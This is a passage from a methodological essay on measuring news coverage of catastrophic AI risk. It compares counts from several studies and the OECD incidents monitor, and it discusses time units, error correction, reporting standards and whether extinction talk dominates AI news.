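where a smaller k means more uneven counts. With a mean of 17 and k = 2, the standard deviation is about 13 instead of 4. *International news flows theory revisited through a space-time interaction model* (2018) chose this model for counts of news stories about different countries, which had a mean of 0.81 and a standard deviation of 4.37. A Poisson distribution with that mean would have a standard deviation of only 0.90.

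The negative binomial still doesn't account for the tendency of busy days to cluster. UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?* describes storms as sudden, heavy coverage lasting at least a week, so seven busy days in a row may reflect a single event. Treating them as seven independent observations would make the interval for the daily average too narrow. Resampling blocks of several weeks reduces this problem because it keeps most storms intact.

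### Days, months and years

When coverage appears to peak can depend on the time unit. In another invented series, 130 stories appear on 30 May of the first year, after a public warning. November of that year stays busy throughout, though no day has more than 45 stories. In the second year, coverage is steady at 400 stories a month.

| Time unit | Apparent peak | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 30 May, first year | 130 |
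| Month | November, first year | 520 |
| Year | Second year | 4,800, compared with 3,600 in the first |

Each of these peaks is valid. The daily chart shows the strongest immediate reaction, the monthly chart shows the busiest sustained period, and the yearly chart shows the higher general level of coverage.

Calendar months can also split coverage of an event. Suppose the warning produced 420 stories in nine days, 220 of them in May and 200 in June. The monthly chart would show two moderately busy months instead of one surge. The real extinction statement came out on 30 May 2023, so monthly counts could split its coverage in the same way. A rolling seven-day total would avoid the split, as long as the chart gives each window's end date.

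*Dynamics of Media Attention* (Traag, Reinanda and colleagues, 2014) found that newspaper attention came in bursts over short periods but looked more like a Poisson process over longer ones. The paper suggests that new issues arise at a steady rate and that each sets off its own burst. Its evidence comes from people whose names appeared in the same articles, so the finding may not apply directly to AI risk, but it fits the practical advice to use longer time units for trends and shorter ones for reactions to events.

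Another weakness of daily series is that nobody can label enough stories to measure precision every day. If the researcher applies the month's precision of 0.80 to a day with 120 hits, the estimate is 96 relevant hits. On the day of a major warning, precision might be 0.95, and the relevant hits would number 114. A monthly correction can therefore understate the peak that a daily chart is meant to show.

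A monthly series is a sensible default for coverage of catastrophic AI risk. Raw counts vary with the length of the month, since March has 11% more days than a 28-day February, but shares of total coverage largely avoid this problem. For years with only a few relevant stories a month, quarterly or yearly figures are safer.

### What a published series must report

Researchers often leave out the information needed to repeat their counts. *Noise Pollution* reviewed 105 studies that collected texts with search terms and analysed them automatically. About 73% gave the terms, but only 12% reported any measure of how well the search worked, and only 12% explained what made a text relevant. Only two studies reported everything that guidelines recommend.

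Another person needs the following to repeat a series on catastrophic AI risk:

| Item | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Query string | The exact text, with brackets, operators and language limits, and the archive's name and settings |
| Source list | Every outlet, its total number of stories in each period, any gaps, and the weights |
| Retrieval date | The date of each search, including later updates |
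| Duplicate rule | The method, threshold and time window, whether it covers the total as well as the hits, and which copy's date counts |
| Codebook | The full coding rule with its hard cases, the number of coders and their agreement before discussion |
| Classifier, if there is one | The exact model version, the prompt or training data, and the cut-off score |
| Error rates by period | Precision and recall, or sensitivity and specificity, with the number of stories behind each and how the researcher chose them |
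| Intervals | What they include, such as labelling samples or the choice of outlets |

The rule for identifying duplicates can be short. *Noise Pollution* counted two articles as duplicates if their first 50 words were the same. Anyone with the text can apply that rule, even if they would prefer a better one.

Error rates should come with the underlying counts. "Precision 0.80" could mean 8 relevant hits out of 10 or 800 out of 1,000, and a reader can't calculate a confidence interval without knowing which.

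Publishing the number of hits for each search term also helps. Rafe and Das did this for their police reports, where one stem, "pregnan", matched 5,318 of the 6,840 reports that the screen flagged. About 2% of the reports that matched only everyday expressions such as "expecting" concerned a pregnant person in the crash. In a series on AI risk, the same list would show when a sudden rise came from a single term, such as "superintelligence".

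The published file should also include the numbers from every step, beginning with the raw hits. A reader who wants to measure circulation can then start from the panel's 160 and 1,040 hits, and one who doubts the recall estimates can replace them without repeating the search.

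## What published counts report and why they differ

Nearly 45% of AI articles on a group of popular news sites used the language of danger. Fewer than 3% of AI articles in a larger news collection mentioned existential risk. The two figures are compatible because the researchers counted different things.

The first comes from *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024). The second follows from data in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). The same three researchers wrote the study mentioned earlier that sorted stories into the MIT AI Risk Repository's seven domains. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts AI incidents in the news and explains its method in *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The table also includes Shen's and Nerlich's counts,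 described earlier.

| Count | Archive and outlets | Period | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryazanov and colleagues | Google searches of 18 popular free sites | May 2022 to May 2023 | Danger language in a sentence about AI | 37.7% of AI articles before ChatGPT, 44.8% after |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | GDELT, 168 sites | January 2022 to October 2024 | A mention of existential risk | 7.24% of articles that report a harm from AI |
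| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | GDELT, 105 sites | January 2022 to October 2024 | A risk in the domain of AI safety, failures and limitations | 19.1% of articles that report a harm from AI |
| OECD monitor | Event Registry, a news database | Total in late June 2026 | An incident or hazard of any kind | About 16,133 incidents and hazards |
| Shen | *Wall Street Journal* | 2016 to 2025 | An AI term and a risk word anywhere in the article | 0.31% of all articles, rising to 7.70% |
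| Nerlich | Nexis, English-language news | 2005 to June 2023 | "Existential risk" and an AI term | Over 2,000 articles |

### Existential risk in 27 countries

Allaham and colleagues used GDELT's article search to find about 1.2 million English-language articles that contained AI keywords. They kept the 163,314 articles from national news outlets that were on a Media Cloud list and had a political rating from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news sources. They could download the text of only 42,853 of these (26%), mostly because of paywalls and missing pages. About 43% of the downloaded articles came from American outlets.

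GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then processed the articles in three steps:

1. It decided whether each article described an effect of AI, good or bad, and accepted 32,439.
2. It wrote a one-sentence summary of each negative effect in those articles. This produced 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles.
3. It put each summary into one category, such as economic harm, privacy or existential risk.

The categories came from a taxonomy of government and company policies, which the researchers expanded while labelling 1,060 summaries by hand. The taxonomy had no category for existential risk, so they added one for human extinction or the collapse of civilisation caused by AI.

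Existential risk appeared in 7.24% of the 16,312 articles with a negative effect, or about 1,181 articles. The percentage is much lower when calculated over a broader set of articles.

| Denominator | Total | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Articles with a negative effect of AI | 16,312 | 7.2% |
| Articles with any effect of AI | 32,439 | 3.6% |
| All downloaded AI articles | 42,853 | 2.8% |
| Everything the outlets published | Not collected | Unknown |

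If AI stories made up 5% of the outlets' output, existential risk would have appeared in about 1 in 700 of their stories. The study also reports that GPT-4o labelled 3.45% of the 47,731 summaries as existential. An article can contain several summaries, so this percentage doesn't measure the same thing as any row in the table.

GPT-4o also put too many summaries in the existential category. Its precision of 0.75 and recall of 0.95 imply that it found 36 of the 38 summaries people had labelled existential but wrongly added about 12 others. If the same error rates apply to whole articles, the corrected share is 7.24% × 0.75 ÷ 0.95, or 5.7%. With so few examples, sampling error in precision alone gives a range of about 4.7% to 6.5%.

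The prompt printed in the paper defines the existential category as unequal access to AI, which is the definition for ethical risks. If GPT-4o received that version, it must have relied on the category's name, "existential_threats". The high recall suggests the name was enough, but anyone repeating the study should correct the definition.

The category also differs from catastrophic AI risk as defined here. A chatbot that explains how to build a biological weapon falls under content safety, alongside hate speech and sexual images, so the 7.24% leaves out some stories about mass deaths. But it includes passing mentions, so a long article about jobs with one paragraph on extinction counts as much as an article entirely about extinction.

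Existential risk received the most attention in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9% of articles with a negative effect, compared with 6.7% in North America. Across all countries, the share was 9.1% in right-biased outlets and 6.8% in left-biased ones. The highest share was 23.1%, in right-biased outlets in Australia and New Zealand, but those outlets supplied very few articles.

### The same press with different categories

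For their six-country study, Allaham and colleagues used the same archive, dates and model, but sorted the harms into the MIT repository's risk domains. They found 12,385 articles that reported a harm, from 105 web domains, and 64.5% of the articles were American.

The domain closest to existential risk is "AI system safety, failures and limitations". It covers AI that pursues its own goals or has dangerous capabilities, but also AI that is merely unreliable or hard to explain. A driverless car that fails in fog would count. Adding up the six countries' figures gives 2,366 articles in this domain, or 19.1% of all articles that reported a harm.

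That is more than two and a half times the 7.24% for existential risk. The choice of countries is unlikely to explain the difference, since the same six supplied 73% of the downloaded articles in the 27-country study. Using the safety domain to measure catastrophic coverage would therefore greatly overstate that coverage.

The accuracy check was smaller than in the other study. The researchers labelled 300 summaries, and GPT-4o had an average F1 score of 0.90 across the seven domains. They also read 50 articles and found that GPT-4o's summaries had captured the harms in 48 of them.

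The national figures for the safety domain range from 14.4% in Australia to 21.4% in Israel. But the *Jerusalem Post* supplied 71% of the Israeli articles and the *Daily Maverick* 72% of the South African ones, so each of those two countries' figures mostly reflects the interests of one newsroom. The *Guardian* supplied 38% of the British articles, so a change in its coverage could noticeably change the British figure.

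The left-right comparison covers only the United States. The percentages below are shares of the articles from each group of outlets that reported a harm.

| Risk domain | Left-biased outlets | Right-biased outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

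Left-biased and right-biased outlets can have similar percentages for a domain but publish very different stories. In the discrimination domain, right-biased outlets complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives, while left-biased outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour. Stories in the safety domain also differed, as described earlier, with extinction appearing mainly in right-biased outlets.

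Right-biased outlets supplied 5.8% of the American articles, and more than half of these came from two sites, Hot Air and NewsBusters. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about larger conservative outlets such as Fox Business, which was in the right-center group.

### Danger language before and after ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues compared news coverage of AI in the six months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with coverage in the six months after. They chose 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, leaving out those that required a subscription, and used Google to search each site for "AI", "ChatGPT" and "Machine Learning". After removing 4,827 duplicates and other unsuitable pages, they had 5,846 articles that mentioned AI.

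They then used a program to label the semantic frames in the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. A frame is a standard type of situation with its own roles. The "Warning" frame, for example, has a speaker and a topic. The researchers picked out the frames related to danger, including some about deception, weapons and crime.

The share of articles with at least one danger frame rose from 37.7% before the launch to 44.8% after it. This is a broad measure. One of the paper's examples of the "Warning" frame is a sentence about artists who warn against using AI-generated images, and another danger frame nearly always came from the word "problem".

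Two people read 200 sentences with danger frames from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the launch and about two-thirds of those from after it. In the rest, AI was often neutral or helped to prevent a harm. Danger frames also rose from 1.76% to 2.19% of all frames. Multiplying these shares by the proportions in which AI was the source of the danger suggests that language presenting AI as a danger became roughly two and a half times as common relative to other language about AI. The change from 37.7% to 44.8% shows little of that increase.

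Much of the increase came from specific misuse, such as fraud and abuse. Broad or unspecified threats from AI also rose, from about 15% of the danger sentences to about 29%. Some of these may have referred to extinction, but the study has no separate category for it. The study period ended on 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement, so it excludes nearly all coverage of the statement.

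The number of articles grew much faster than the share with danger language. The monthly average rose from 132 to 842, a little over sixfold, although the paper's abstract describes the increase as tenfold. Multiplying these averages by the danger shares gives about 50 articles a month with danger language before the launch and 377 after it. The number of such articles therefore rose more than sevenfold, while their share rose by less than a fifth.

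The search engine may account for part of the growth in articles. Ryazanov and colleagues mention signs that Google favours recent pages, and only about 1% of the Fox News articles came from the first six months. Repeating the search in Factiva or Media Cloud would show how much of the growth was real.

### The OECD's incidents and hazards

The OECD monitor counts events instead of articles. It defines an incident as an event in which AI led to harm, such as an injury, a violation of rights or damage to property, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Its data come from Event Registry, which processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event.

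Since November 2024, the monitor has worked as follows:

1. It collects events that Event Registry has tagged with AI concepts, about 1,000 a day.
2. GPT-4o-mini reads a summary of each event and removes those that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. GPT-4o checks the rest.
3. The models classify the individual articles in the same way. If two of an event's three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard even if its summary suggested an incident.
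4. Another model writes a title and summary and records details such as the type of harm and its severity. It uses three articles from different outlets.
5. The system finds the ten existing events with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

Articles can be added to an event for up to four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events, so a long court case could count several times. A burst of 500 articles about one accident should count once.

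The documentation gives two averages, about 10 and about 30 incidents and hazards a day. At 30 a day, the monitor would have recorded some 18,000 between November 2024 and the end of June 2026, more than its total of about 16,133 for all years. The higher average may therefore cover only a recent period, or it may count events before the system groups them.

The monitor's total can't be used as a count of catastrophic-risk coverage. One entry from June 2026, for example, covers a Finnish plan to use AI throughout the public sector and the concerns it raised about jobs. An extinction warning might not count as a hazard, because a statement by scientists isn't itself a development, use or malfunction of AI. A researcher could filter the entries by severity, but would still need to read a sample.

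The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) groups the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes take up a growing share of the coverage, some take up a shrinking share, and others come and go. A theme with a shrinking share may still be receiving more coverage than before.

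The same distinction applies to incidents as a whole. The OECD notes on its website that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Long-term comparisons need care because the monitor used older machine-learning methods before November 2024, and the OECD has been reclassifying earlier events to match the current methods.

TIME describes another attempt to find trends in reported incidents, which uses an AI tool to sort them by type of harm and severity. Its results show that the increase has been uneven across risk domains, although the developers haven't fully validated the tool. One researcher, Mylius, is also helping to adapt techniques from disease surveillance to handle noise in media reports.

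None of the counts compared here is a regularly updated series on catastrophic AI risk. The OECD monitor is up to date but covers every kind of harm, and the AI Uncertainty Index is monthly but concerns AI's economic effects.

### Does extinction dominate AI news?

Some critics argue that talk of an AI apocalypse draws attention away from the problems AI is already causing. Ball's article calls such fantasies a distraction, and a *Nature* editorial asks people to stop talking about AI doomsday. Researchers can check part of this argument by comparing how many articles mention each kind of harm.

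| Harm in the 27-country study | Share of articles with a negative effect |
|---|---|
| Economic harm, including job losses | 25.3% |
| Deception and manipulation | 18.5% |
| Privacy violations | 13.6% |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% |
| Existential risk | 7.2% |
| Environmental harm | 1.9% |

Economic harm appeared in three and a half times as many articles as extinction, and privacy and discrimination each appeared in nearly twice as many, so extinction didn't dominate by number of articles. Allaham and colleagues conclude that the press was more concerned with harms people were already experiencing than with public figures' warnings about superintelligence. Counting only articles mainly about extinction would lower its share further, though the same rule would shrink the other categories too.

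The critics have a better case on the environment. Existential risk appeared in almost four times as many articles as environmental harm, or about three times as many after correcting for GPT-4o's errors. Someone who thinks data centres' energy and water use deserves more attention could reasonably point to that gap. But the gap doesn't show that stories about extinction displaced stories about energy, since editors might otherwise have run stories about something else.

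A subject can also be prominent without appearing in many articles. A famous scientist's warning might lead the evening news, while fifty stories about office chatbots run in the business pages. Ryazanov and colleagues found that executives, political leaders and experts played a bigger role in AI coverage after ChatGPT's launch. People like these signed the extinction statement, and their names could have given it prominence beyond its share of articles.

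Averages can also hide short periods of intense coverage. The 27-country sample spans 34 months. If each month had the same number of articles, existential risk could have appeared in 20% of articles for four months and 5.5% for the other thirty, and the average would still be 7.2%. A reader who followed the news closely in those four months might remember extinction as a much bigger subject than it was over the whole period.

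Neither study measured where articles appeared on a site or how many people read them. To test the claim about prominence, a researcher could count headlines and homepage stories separately and calculate the shares by week. Reading logs, like those in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, would show whether stories about extinction attracted more readers than other stories about AI.

Prominent coverage doesn't necessarily distract people from other harms, because that depends on how readers respond to it. In survey experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found that existential-risk narratives didn't reduce concern about immediate harms.

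The evidence on the volume of coverage also ends in October 2024 and comes mostly from free-to-read articles. It counts against the claim that extinction dominated English-language AI news in those years, but coverage may have changed since.

### Where the gaps come from

Some of the largest differences come from how harm is defined. Allaham and colleagues found that 38% of AI articles mentioned a negative effect, while the OECD figures imply that 1% to 3% of AI events are incidents or hazards. An interview about a new chatbot that includes a sentence on job losses would count in the first study, but it wouldn't normally be an incident or a hazard.

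Counts with different denominators can show opposite trends. Shen found that the share of *Wall Street Journal* articles mentioning AI and a risk word rose almost 25-fold in nine years, while the OECD reports a fall in incidents as a share of AI news. Both can be true because Shen divided by everything the newspaper published, so the share rises as AI coverage grows. The OECD divides by AI news, which removes the effect of that growth.

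The choice of outlets also affects the counts, but its effect is harder to measure. Ryazanov and colleagues left out subscription sites because retrieving paywalled articles is technically difficult and raises ethical and legal issues. In the GDELT studies, paywalls and missing pages removed most of the articles the researchers meant to include. If a newspaper's technology stories were free but its opinion columns were behind a paywall, only the free stories would be counted. Shen's study has the opposite limitation, since it covers only one newspaper, which has a paywall.

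The studies also handle reprints differently. In the earlier example, an archive held a Reuters story about an AI warning, 40 reprints of it and two other newspapers' own reports. The GDELT studies don't mention removing reprints, so they could count all 43 articles. Ryazanov and colleagues removed near-copies, which would leave three. The OECD would count one event at most. If extinction warnings are reprinted more often than other AI stories, the 7.24% overstates how often journalists wrote about existential risk, but it may still be a fair measure of how often outlets published something about it.

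### Results that more than one study supports

Most AI articles don't describe AI as harmful. In the 27-country study, GPT-4o found no negative effect in 62% of articles. Ryazanov and colleagues found no danger language about AI in 55% to 62% of articles, depending on the period, even though their measure was broad enough to include the word "problem". The two studies used different searches and different groups of sites, so their results support each other reasonably independently.

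Everyday harms also receive more coverage than extinction. In the 27-country study, economic harm and deception are the largest of the detailed categories. Ryazanov and colleagues read sentences about danger and attributed much of the increase to fraud and other specific misuse. Neither study provides evidence that catastrophic risk makes up most of the coverage of AI's dangers.

The growth of AI news explains much of the growth in stories about AI's risks. Articles with danger language increased more than sevenfold after ChatGPT's launch, mainly because there were more articles about AI. The OECD similarly observed that incidents are getting more attention but a smaller share of AI news. A rising count of catastrophic-risk stories should therefore appear next to the total number of AI stories, so readers can see whether catastrophic-risk coverage grew faster than AI news as a whole.

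Both GDELT studies suggest that right-biased outlets pay more attention to extinction than left-biased ones do. The two studies are weaker evidence than two independent ones would be, because they share an archive, a model, a source of political ratings and probably many of the same articles. A test with Factiva or ProQuest would be more convincing, especially if it included large conservative newspapers and counted news reports separately from opinion columns.
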